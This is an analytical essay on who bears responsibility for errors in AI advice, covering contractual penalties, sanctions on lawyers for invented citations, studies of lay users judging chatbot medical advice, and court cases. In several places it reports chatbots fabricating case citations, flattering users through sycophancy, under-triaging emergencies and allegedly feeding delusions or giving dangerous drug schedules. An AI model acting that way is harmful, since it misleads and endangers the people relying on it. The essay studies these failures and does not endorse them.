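*Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, the formal model Bauer published in September 2026, deals with a penalty that a firm accepts by contract, not fines on users. The firm sells work produced with AI and says it employs people who can take over when the AI fails. It promises to pay the client a set sum if the work fails.

The client cannot tell from a good report whether the firm that produced it has competent staff. A firm without them would fail more often and could not afford to make a large promise. A large enough promise therefore helps the client identify firms that have kept their staff capable.

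Clients cannot always prove a failure, so the payment a firm promises if its work fails has to exceed the client's loss. If the client would lose £100,000 and could prove the failure 85% of the time, the firm must promise about £118,000. If the client checks the work with a system built on the same model as the firm's, the two systems might make the same mistakes. If these shared mistakes hid a third of the failures that the client could otherwise prove, the promised payment would have to rise to about £176,000.

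Courts must then be willing to enforce a payment larger than the loss. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2015, English courts have struck down a clause requiring such a payment only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the injured party. Bauer assumes a court will recognise an interest in keeping human reviewers capable only if such promises would work in the case before it, given what people expect courts to enforce. In the version calibrated to England, a court enforces a payment of four times the loss if it recognises the interest, and only the loss otherwise.

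This makes the law depend on expectations about the law. If people expect courts to enforce m times the loss, the next expectation will be

1 + 3 × F(m)

where F(m) is the share of cases in which a promise worth m times the loss would be large enough. A *fixed point* is a value of m that reproduces itself. The English version has three, at 1, 1.77 and 4. Expectations that start above 1.77 rise towards 4, and those that start below it fall to 1. At 1, no promise can show that a firm has capable staff, because proof of failure is never certain.

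A firm also cannot credibly promise more than it can pay. If insurers stop covering AI and firms can pay only 1.5 times the loss, expectations fall below 1.77 in the third period. They recover if the insurance returns after one period, but not if it returns once they have fallen that far. When Bauer adds random shocks, expectations can recover even from the lowest point, but this can take an extremely long time.

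A computer has checked the model's core proofs, so any doubts are about its assumptions. Bauer chose the numbers to fit legal sources rather than estimating them from market data, and knows of no court that has recognised this interest. It is also far from obvious that a judge would make enforcement depend on whether such promises work in the market.

The model is still useful because it describes a penalty that could raise d. A fine gives an individual a reason to check with whatever skill and information they have, while a promise by the firm gives the firm a reason to hire and train people who can catch the errors.

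### Invented citations

Courts provide a rough field test of the incentive argument because lawyers can easily check whether a case exists. In a controlled experiment with about 100 legal drafting requests, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations. If each citation carries that risk independently, a document with ten citations has about a 49% chance of including an invented one.

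Looking up ten cases might cost a lawyer $50 and would catch almost every invented one. With a penalty of $3,000, checking would save the lawyer nearly $1,500 on average if courts always noticed invented cases, and about $74 if they noticed one time in 20. Both savings exceed the $50 cost, so lawyers should check even without considering their reputations, but hundreds have not. Some did not know the risk. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, the lawyers did not realise that ChatGPT could invent cases and cited nine that did not exist.

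The English courts set out the duty to check in June 2025, after a barrister cited fictitious cases in a homeless man's claim against a London council. One of the fictitious cases, *El Gendi*, had the citation number of a real case about a charity's business rates, so anyone who looked up the number would have seen the mistake. The barrister also made an error that a search for fake cases would not have caught, writing that the law "requires" a council to provide accommodation during a review when the statute uses the word "may".

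The High Court's *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough* (2025), known as *Ayinde*, requires lawyers who use AI for research to check the results against authoritative sources before they advise a client or address a court. These sources include the government's legislation database, the National Archives' collection of judgments and reputable legal publishers. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, just as they are responsible for a trainee's work. The court also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, and warned that it might ask in future cases whether they had.

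Conditions here favour the user-responsibility rule, because the lawyer has the skill and the sources to check the output, and checking takes little effort. It is also fair to hold managers responsible, since they can make the check a required step before filing.

### How courts punish lawyers

An English court can publicly criticise the lawyer, make them pay the costs they have wasted or refer them to their regulator. The *Ayinde* judgment states that criticism alone will rarely be enough. Contempt of court can bring up to two years in prison, but it requires more than carelessness. The lawyer must know that the material is false or lack an honest belief that it is true.

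In June 2025, the High Court decided against contempt proceedings for the two lawyers who had cited fictitious cases in *Ayinde* and a separate case heard with it, according to the New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025). Another judge had already referred the *Ayinde* legal team to their regulators and ordered them to pay wasted costs, the journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025) reports. That judge could not establish that AI had invented the team's five fake citations.

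American penalties vary more. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) found fines from $250 to $7,500 under Rule 11, which governs filings in federal courts. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in a public database of cases. Only 158 listed an amount above $1, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000. These amounts include awards of legal fees as well as fines.

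Courts have recently become harsher. In June 2026, a judge in Mississippi removed all four lawyers from a case in which both sides had filed invented citations, and barred two of them from the district's courts for two years, according to Steptoe. The same month, a federal appeals court fined two immigration lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court suggested that lesser sanctions might have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they tried to correct the filing. Such leniency gives lawyers a good reason to admit their mistakes, but it also lowers the penalty for not checking.

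Rodriguez thinks American sanctions have failed to deter lawyers. A penalty deters best when it is certain, severe and quick, and Rule 11 makes penalties less certain and slower. A lawyer who spots that an opponent has cited a fake case must give the opponent 21 days to withdraw it before asking the court for sanctions. An opponent who withdraws it may face no penalty. Rodriguez would abolish this grace period for invented material and let courts compensate the other side more often.

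In *Reasonable or Overreach?*, Artigliere and Hamilton (2025) question whether harsh sanctions are justified, given that invented citations typically do little substantive harm. They want courts to distinguish reckless lawyers from those who made an honest mistake. The distinction is fair, but the harm can be serious. A Georgia court refused to reopen a woman's divorce, and its order, which her husband's lawyer had drafted, relied on non-existent cases.

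### People without a lawyer

Most people caught with invented citations are not lawyers. Vaquill counted 885 American entries for self-represented litigants, about 60% of the total. Lee (2026) provisionally attributed 64 of the 100 entries in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* to self-represented litigants and 18 to lawyers. Lee warns that these figures do not show which group makes more errors. Nobody knows how many people in either group use AI.

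Self-represented litigants already have a strong reason to get the law right, because they may otherwise lose their home or their claim. A fine adds to L, but their main difficulties are with the other parts of the formula. They may not know that chatbots invent cases, and Liu and colleagues point out that official instructions for people without lawyers do not mention this risk. Checking is also harder for them because they often lack access to commercial legal databases.

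Better tools can reduce this difference. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the Free Law Project, an American nonprofit. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a GPT-5 agent with search tools caught every non-existent case but only 18.2% of wrong page references, mainly because free databases often leave out the official page numbers. In Canada, a free national database lets people without a lawyer check whether a case exists, so courts there can reasonably expect that of them.

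A layperson who finds a case may still not know whether it supports their argument. The agent caught 84% of misrepresented cases, but a litigant still has to judge whether its warnings are right. A court can therefore fairly expect anyone with access to a free database to confirm that a case exists, but it should be slower to punish a layperson for misunderstanding a real case.

Courts have fined some self-represented litigants. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* counted at least 24 in the United States since the second half of 2023, including one who had to pay more than $66,000. Many of these litigants had also brought abusive or repetitive claims, so the penalties are weak evidence of how courts treat an ordinary person who trusted a chatbot.

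### Why the number of cases cannot show whether sanctions work

Most of these figures come from the database of Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. Vaquill counted 4 American entries involving lawyers in it for 2023, 14 for 2024 and 207 for 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported about 712 cases worldwide, some 90% of them from 2025. By late November 2026 there were 2,334 cases.

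The rise has since slowed. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. The recent figures may grow as Charlotin finds more decisions. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the total leaves 944 from earlier years, well above the 712 in Bloomberg Government's article.

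The earlier increase does not establish Rodriguez's conclusion that sanctions do not deter, because the number of lawyers using AI was also growing. If 200 of 10,000 AI-assisted filings contained invented cases one year, and 500 of 50,000 did the next, the number of bad filings would have more than doubled while the error rate halved. Sanctions might have caused that lower rate, which a count of bad filings would not show.

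The recent fall does not show that sanctions work either. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, which reduce p without making anyone check more. Liu and colleagues found no steady improvement in free ChatGPT models up to GPT-5.1, but that model is now a year old and many lawyers use paid tools. More lawyers may also be checking. The count also depends on how often judges and opponents look for fake cases and how many courts mention them in written decisions.

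Researchers have measured the problem better in science. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audits 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimates that 146,932 references from 2025 were invented. The researchers examined the references themselves, so they did not have to rely on complaints.

A similar audit of court filings would give an error rate, but that rate could fall simply because models improved. To isolate the effect of sanctions, researchers would need random samples of filings from courts that raised their penalties and from similar courts that did not, before and after the change. If invented citations fell faster in the stricter courts, that would be good evidence that the threat of punishment makes lawyers check.

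## Whether lay and vulnerable users can scrutinise advice

A patient who reads at home that methotrexate should be taken daily has a strong reason to check, because the mistake could kill them. A fine or the threat of a lawsuit would add very little to that reason. The patient's safety depends on whether a check would find the error. Most research on how ordinary people handle a chatbot's advice has been in medicine.

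### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to respond to medical scenarios as if they were at home. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

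The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| **Models alone** | 94.9% | 56.3% |
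| **People with a model** | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| **People without a model** | About 47% | About the same as people with a model |

The 47% is an estimate. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so if a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

The chatbots made people worse at naming the illness and no better at deciding what to do. The second result matters more for safety, because someone who goes to hospital in time will usually be fine even if they suspected the wrong illness. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

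The models' low accuracy in choosing the right course of action is also a problem for the user-responsibility rule. A participant who always followed the model would have done the wrong thing in more than four cases out of ten, so participants would have had to overrule the model often to meet the rule.

### Where the exchange failed

Some of the loss came from people giving the chatbot incomplete information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, far less often than when they had the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information. The participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

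Participants also did little better than random when choosing among the chatbot's suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. If people could tell the good suggestions from the bad ones, the second percentage would have been much higher.

The models also made mistakes that no user could have noticed. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care. It told the other, who had no way of knowing about the first conversation, to lie down in a dark room.

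Some participants handled the chatbots well. One held back some details and later used them to test the conditions the model suggested, which is a good way to check advice without medical training. Others steered the conversation away from a mistake. But another participant explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

A doctor would have asked about many of the missing details. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), resident physicians and AI models each questioned a simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The physicians diagnosed 29 correctly and the models 16. The physicians asked questions that could separate one illness from another, while the models asked general ones. Simulated patients who had low literacy or gave misleading accounts easily led the models astray. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* similarly reports that chatbots that did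 well on fuller case histories were wrong 80% of the time when they had only the limited information available early on. It would be unfair to blame a patient for leaving out a symptom that a competent doctor would have asked about.

The Oxford participants were imagining an illness, so they felt none of the fear that a real one brings. They also read about their symptoms instead of feeling them. These differences could bias the results in either direction.

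The researchers repeated the experiment with AI models playing the patients, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their scores were unrelated to how real people had done on the same scenarios. A developer that tests a medical chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore badly overestimate its safety, which is a good reason for a duty of care to include tests with real people.

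### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had an AI model answer questions from a website where doctors answer patients. Four physicians judged the accuracy of the AI's answers. In experiments with 300 people, participants who did not know the source rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and said they would probably follow them. When asked whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer, they were right about half the time, no better than chance, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

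The study slightly overstates the problem. It classed an answer as low-accuracy if most of the physicians thought it was only "maybe" accurate, so participants may have been right to accept some of these answers. But another experiment, reported in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026), also found a wide gap between lay and expert judgement. Experts and non-experts agreed on whether ChatGPT was right for only 34% of 94 answers.

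Explanations make lay people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it is correct. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study published in August 2026, in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to family doctors, used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. Plain-language explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the tool was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy stayed steady even when the tool gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. The lead researcher, Orson Xu, thinks experts test an explanation against what they already know, while other people can treat it as part of the evidence.

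If both figures are percentage points, lay people gain on average from a tool that is right more than about 62% of the time. With a tool that is right 90% of the time, they would gain nearly ten points. This is a good reason to give people the tool, but not to rely on them to catch its errors.

Legal advice seems to persuade people in a similar way. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), people who did not know the source were more willing to act on an AI model's advice than on a lawyer's. The AI's advice was harder to read, and the researchers suggest participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. The experiment measured which advice people preferred and whether they could recognise its source. It did not test whether they could spot a legal error, and the AI's advice may have been sound.

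Financial questions probably cause the same difficulties, although this is an inference from the medical studies. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to move an old workplace pension may not mention that it guarantees an income for life, because they don't know that this matters. If the advice is wrong, they may not find out for 20 years, whereas the methotrexate patient falls ill within days.

### Whether newer models solve the problem

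The Oxford trial took place in autumn 2024, and its models are now old. The closest repeat with a different model is a Chinese trial that compared people using DeepSeek with people using a search engine. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* (2025) lists 6,360 participants and a completion date of July 2025, but the researchers do not appear to have published their results.

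Newer models help when someone has already set out the problem. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026), 162 people answered questions from the American medical licensing exam and then saw an AI model's analysis. GPT-5.1 led people to correct a wrong answer in 25.6% of trials and to abandon a right one in 2.4%. But the participants reported having medical training or experience, and each question came with all the relevant facts and a list of possible answers. They could not leave out a symptom, which is how many of the Oxford conversations went wrong.

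OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for consumers in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes 960 responses to 60 cases written by clinicians. In 52% of the emergencies, the tool recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that the tool's advice also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when family or friends in the scenario played down the symptoms. Patients often repeat such reassurance, and few would suspect that doing so could change the advice.

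*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) objects that the test resembled an exam, and tries five newer models on messages more like those a patient would write. The objection is reasonable, because people don't write to chatbots in exam questions. But neither test involved human users, so they can't show whether better models have fixed the problems in how people and chatbots communicate. A model that asked better questions could solve much of the first problem, but people would still have to choose among its suggestions.

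Developers do correct particular errors. Illingworth (2026), in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, retells the case of a 60-year-old man who read in ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride, and ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital, hallucinating and believing that his neighbour was poisoning him. In October 2026, Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots and none repeated the mistake, though Illingworth still worried about what they left out.

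### Warnings

Companies often point to warnings as a reason to hold users responsible. Two studies seem to disagree about how often chatbots still give them. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked models 500 medical questions and looked for an explicit statement that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. These disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the one 2022 model tested and 0.97% of answers from the 2025 models. Over the whole period, they were least common in answers about medication safety, at 2.5%, so the methotrexate patient would probably not see one.

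*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) also counted advice to see a professional, which Sharma and colleagues left out. Of 908 answers from four models in July 2025, 97% gave this advice, though the chatbots had mostly stopped describing their own limits.

Advice to see a professional has the same weakness as a general warning that AI can make mistakes. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, and 97% of right and wrong answers alike carry the same warning. An answer with that warning is still 5% likely to be wrong. In Reis's study, two raters judged that about a third of the patients could safely look after themselves or wait, yet GPT-4o told most of these patients to see a professional too. The models gave more urgent warnings to people with more serious symptoms, which helps users judge how ill they might be, but not whether the rest of the answer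 is right.

*Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports a survey in which 63 people had used chatbots for health information. Only 12 of them had checked the information elsewhere, and 30 had followed the advice. People checked information from search engines more often, and also followed it more often. Chatbot users may check less partly because they intend to rely on the answer less. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* cites experiments in which people were less inclined to follow a chatbot than a physician, but notes that this research rests largely on what people say they would do.

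None of this evidence isolates the effect of a warning. To do that, researchers would have to give people the same answer with and without a warning, and record who noticed it and what they did next. In Reis's study, GPT-4o explicitly referred 88% of patients to a professional. If it did the same in the Oxford trial, that advice seems to have had little effect, because GPT-4o users there did not judge their situation to be significantly more urgent than the control group did. Clinicians also followed wrong advice on chest X-rays after a warning that the system was unreliable, which is another reason to doubt that warnings work.

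Xu suggests that a health chatbot should sometimes tell people, "You should not rely heavily on this answer." This is better than a standard disclaimer because it would not appear with every answer. If the developer reserved the warning for doubtful answers, it would be fair to expect users to heed it.

### What to expect of an ordinary adult

Ordinary adults can fairly be expected to use information they already have, such as the label on a box of tablets, to obey a specific warning, and to ask a pharmacist before changing the dose of a prescribed drug if they can easily reach one. The man who ate bromide did not need to know it was toxic to realise that he should ask someone before experimenting on himself for three months.

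It is unreasonable to expect lay users to know which symptoms to mention or which of three plausible illnesses they have. The Oxford participants could do neither reliably, even though the trial used common conditions. A court deciding on contributory negligence should not fault users for failing to recognise that a fluent answer was wrong.

### Children and adolescents

Children use AI for more than homework. Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March and found that nearly a quarter use AI every day. Hews (2026), in *The New Homework Helper, Counselor And Friend?*, reports that many of them ask it about their health, feelings and life decisions. According to Local News Matters' *Kids increasingly turn to AI before adults for help with school* (2026), 20% of the children who use AI, and 42% of daily users, said they would find it hard to stop for a month.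 Among daily users, 19% sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do.

Lonelier children were more likely to turn to AI for social and emotional support, though the survey cannot show which caused the other. Either way, the children who use AI most for personal advice may have the fewest people to discuss that advice with. The survey company reached the children through their parents, so it may have missed those whose parents take the least interest.

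These figures measure how much children use AI, but not how well they judge it. There is better evidence on the chatbots themselves. In Common Sense Media's October test, ChatGPT for Teens did not reliably refer teenagers in crisis to help. The test covered disordered eating and impaired reality as well as suicide and self-harm. The group rated the product an "unacceptable risk", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Families have also sued over the deaths of teenagers, but their lawsuits contain allegations about individual cases and can't be used to estimate how common such harm is.

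English courts already judge children's carelessness by what a child of the same age could be expected to do, and this test suits chatbot use well. A nine-year-old should not be expected to scrutinise medical advice at all. A 16-year-old might fairly be expected to know that a chatbot can be wrong and to ask an adult before taking an unfamiliar drug, but only if someone has taught them to. SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026) reports that more than four in ten of the children surveyed had never talked with a parent about AI safety, and that only just over half had learned at school how to use AI safely.

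Teenagers in crisis need a different standard from teenagers asking about homework, because distress can take away judgement they would otherwise have.

### Suicidal crisis, psychosis and mania

Mental illness can change how a person weighs advice. Someone who is suicidal may look for agreement that their situation is hopeless. A person with psychosis may hold a false belief so firmly that they read a neutral answer as proof of it. Someone in a manic episode may feel certain about a plan to spend their savings and see no reason to ask for a second opinion. Following a warning to be careful requires the judgement that the illness has impaired.

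Chatbots can make this worse by agreeing too readily. Cheng and colleagues cite research on *sycophancy*, a tendency of AI models to please people by endorsing their opinions. If a chatbot calls a business idea brilliant, an ordinary user may discount the praise, but a person with mania may immediately resign from their job.

Most of the measured evidence comes from tests in which researchers write the messages. *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds* (Pye, 2026) reports that, in the independent test of ChatGPT Health, alerts for suicidal users appeared inconsistently. This is a serious fault because a developer can test for it, while a person in crisis can't be expected to notice that an alert is missing. Such tests record the chatbot's answers but not what a person in crisis does next, and researchers could not ethically give suicidal people bad advice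 to find out.

Most evidence about what happens to real people comes from case reports and lawsuits, such as the one reported in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice* (2026). Case reports can show that a kind of harm is possible, but not how often it happens. They also don't show how many people a chatbot persuaded to call a crisis line, because conversations that go well aren't written up. Causes are also hard to separate. The man who ate bromide became psychotic because of the bromide, whereas someone who was already ill might have developed the same delusion without a chatbot.

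People should have no duty to scrutinise advice during an acute crisis. This exemption should depend on being in crisis, not on having a diagnosis, because many people with bipolar disorder are well most of the time and can then judge advice as capably as anyone else. It may be reasonable to encourage them to prepare while they are well, for instance by choosing a relative whom the chatbot would suggest they call during a crisis. If they have not prepared, that should not be held against them later.

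### People with cognitive impairment

Dementia, brain injuries and learning disabilities cause different difficulties. A woman with dementia might ask a chatbot whether she should take her methotrexate today, and the chatbot might correctly tell her to take it once a week. If she takes it, forgets, and asks again the next morning, she could take another dose and be poisoned, even though every answer was accurate.

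The trials described above provide very little evidence about people like her. The Oxford team recruited adults through an online panel and asked them to read a scenario, hold a conversation and complete two surveys, which would have excluded most people with a serious impairment. We can reasonably infer that people with such impairments would find it at least as hard as the participants did to choose among a chatbot's suggestions, but we cannot estimate how hard from these results.

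The fair standard depends on the task. A man with a mild learning disability may be unable to compare two leaflets but able to follow a short instruction to show the answer to his support worker. It would be fair to expect him to do that if someone had explained it to him. For the woman with dementia, the useful precautions are for other people to take. A carer or pharmacist can put the tablets in a weekly dispenser, and a developer can make the chatbot ask when she took the last dose. If a care home gave her the chatbot without checking that she could use it safely, the home should answer for that.

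### People with no affordable professional

Someone may be able to judge advice with a little help but have nobody to ask. Reis cites a survey in which people without regular access to primary care were particularly likely to consult AI about their health. These people may be unable to follow a chatbot's advice to see a doctor, just as someone who can't afford a solicitor may be unable to follow its recommendation to get legal advice.

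Chatbot advice should be compared with what these users would otherwise do. A chatbot that is worse than a doctor may still be better than a guess. In the Oxford study, though, people who used the internet or their own knowledge did at least as well as those with a chatbot. That study tested diagnosis with older models, and a chatbot may be more useful for explaining a hospital letter or working out what to ask in the only appointment someone can afford.

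Lay and vulnerable users should have to make checks that are free and within reach, such as reading the leaflet in the box or ringing a public advice line. They should not lose a claim because they did not pay for a consultation. Otherwise, the poorest users would bear the most risk from the same wrong answer.

### The argument against presuming incapacity

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that people can make their own decisions unless it is proved that they cannot. It requires capacity to be assessed separately for each decision, and an unwise choice is not enough to show incapacity. A rule that treated every lay user as unable to judge a chatbot would reverse that presumption for millions of people, including the Oxford participant who held back details to test the model.

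Restricting access can also cause deaths. Suppose 1,000 people without a doctor develop dangerous symptoms, and 400 of them would seek care in time on their own. With a chatbot, 120 of the other 600 also go to hospital, but 20 of the 400 stay at home because its answers reassure them. Switching the chatbot off would protect those 20 and harm the 120. Age limits raise a similar problem, since a teenager who is afraid to talk to their parents may lose a source of accurate information about contraception or abuse.

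This is a strong argument against bans and blanket refusals, but a much weaker one for making users bear the loss. The 20 people who stayed at home could be free to use the chatbot and still have a claim against a developer that never tested how it responds to dangerous symptoms. Similarly, people choose to drive, and nobody thinks it insults them to hold the manufacturer liable for faulty brakes.

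The two questions are connected because a developer that fears legal claims may make its chatbot refuse to answer. That fear would ease if users were expected to take more responsibility as the tools gave them more help in judging the advice. A user who ignores a chatbot's question about a missing symptom, its warning that an answer is doubtful and its advice on whom to ring has made a choice, in a way that the patient who was told only "ten milligrams once a day" has not.

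## What courts have decided when users relied on chatbots

Judges have had few chances to decide how carefully people must check what a chatbot tells them. Two well-known cases have ended in judgments, one about an air fare and the other about a false accusation. People who say a chatbot injured them have filed many claims and settled some, but no such claim has reached a verdict.

An *allegation* is one side's account of what happened, which no court has yet tested. A *procedural ruling* decides whether, where or how a case continues, but not who should win. In a *settlement*, the parties agree to end the case, usually for money and without anyone admitting fault. Only a *judgment* decides the claim itself. The main cases have reached these stages:

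| Case | What went wrong, according to the person suing | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| ***Moffatt v. Air Canada*** | An airline's chatbot misstated its refund rules | Judgment for the customer, 2024 |
| ***Walters v. OpenAI*** | ChatGPT invented an accusation of embezzlement | Judgment for OpenAI, 2025 |
| ***Garcia v. Character Technologies*** | A 14-year-old killed himself after using a companion chatbot | Procedural ruling, 2025; settlement, 2026 |
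| ***ChatGPT Product Liability Cases***, including *Raine* | ChatGPT encouraged suicide or delusions | Procedural ruling, 2026 |
| ***Lyons v. OpenAI*** | ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who killed his mother and himself | Procedural ruling, 2026 |
| **Medical advice claims** | ChatGPT gave patients dangerous advice | Allegations |
| **State attorneys general's claims** | OpenAI misled the public about safety | Allegations |

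### A customer who could have checked

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. The answer linked to a page with the real rule, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused to pay.

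In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims online, ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline had denied responsibility for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

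Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer on the linked page. This argument is close to the user-responsibility rule, and the facts favored it because Moffatt could have checked the answer in a minute without any expertise. The tribunal still thought it reasonable to rely on the chatbot. A customer had no reason to know that one part of the website was more accurate than another, and the airline could not explain why customers should double-check.

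The tribunal therefore assumed that Moffatt could check the answer but had no duty to. That is more generous to users than a rule that excuses only those who cannot judge an output. It makes sense when a business answers questions about its own policies, because the business decides the right answer and can correct the chatbot.

The reasoning would readily apply to a hospital whose own chatbot gave its patients the wrong methotrexate dose. It is harder to apply to a general chatbot, whose developer does not set the rules on medicines and may have warned users not to rely on its answers. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, whereas a deployer with good test results could argue that it had taken reasonable care.

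### Warnings and a reader who was not deceived

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation over false output that ChatGPT had given someone else. In 2023, Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. The summary wrongly described the lawsuit, which had nothing to do with Walters, as accusing him of embezzling the group's money.

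Riehl already had the text of the lawsuit. ChatGPT accurately summarised passages he pasted in, but invented the accusation after he gave it a link that it said it could not open. Riehl doubted the answer, soon found that it was false and never published it.

A Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. The judge gave three reasons, each of which was enough to defeat the claim:

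- **Meaning:** a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and what Riehl knew.
- **Fault:** Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI had worked to reduce false outputs and had warned users about them.
- **Damage:** Walters had suffered no loss for which he could recover damages.

OpenAI's warnings mattered to the first two reasons, so the case is a success for developers that warn their users. The judge also rejected the idea that releasing a model that makes mistakes is careless in itself, because accepting it would amount to strict liability.

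But the judgment leaves open whether a similar warning would defeat a patient's claim over a wrong dose. Defamation concerns what a statement makes readers believe about someone, so a statement they don't believe does little damage to that person's reputation. In a claim over advice, the user did believe the answer and acted on it, and the court has to decide whether that was reasonable and whether the developer should have prevented the harm.

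Riehl was also an unusually capable user. He had the source, knew that ChatGPT could be wrong, and had enough experience of the subject to find the accusation suspicious. ChatGPT's warning gave him a reason to compare its answer with the source, but the methotrexate patient may have nothing to compare the answer with. A court that applied *Walters* to the patient without considering this difference would be assuming that every reader can check an answer as an editor can.

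### Claims over medical advice

Several claims filed in 2026 are much closer to the methotrexate example. In one, reported in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He says the advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage of the arteries in the lungs usually caused by a blood clot.

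The parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy have sued OpenAI over her death earlier in the year. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that controlled her seizures, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Doctors normally reduce such drugs gradually because stopping too fast can cause severe seizures. The right pace depends on the drug, the dose and the patient's history, so a schedule with dates and falling doses could look careful to a patient and still be much too fast.

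In a third case, reported by CBS News, a man says ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on treatment for his mental health problems.

The epilepsy case and the mental health case both involve claims that ChatGPT gave medical advice without a licence. In a similar lawsuit from March 2026, listed by AI Law Wiki, the insurer Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence through ChatGPT.

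Licensing laws are useful to these claimants. Legislators require doctors to have a licence partly because patients can't tell a competent doctor from a dangerous one by listening to them. If the same laws cover a chatbot, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that the patient should have recognised bad advice.

OpenAI could reply that a chatbot provides information, as a medical textbook does, and that only a person can practise medicine. That comparison is weaker if ChatGPT wrote a schedule for a particular patient. Even if a court agreed that OpenAI needed a licence, the family might still have to prove that the schedule was careless. In a 1926 case about a patient who became paralysed after treatment by an unlicensed chiropractor, New York's highest court held that the missing licence did not show that the treatment was bad. New York later changed this rule by statute.

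Causation may be the hardest thing for the pastor to prove. If he would have waited just as long without ChatGPT, his claim fails however bad the advice was. OpenAI could point out that participants in the Oxford trial tended to underestimate how urgent their symptoms were whether or not they used a chatbot. The pastor's best evidence would be a conversation in which he proposed going to hospital and changed his mind because of ChatGPT's replies. A patient who asked only what might be causing chest pain would have a weaker case.

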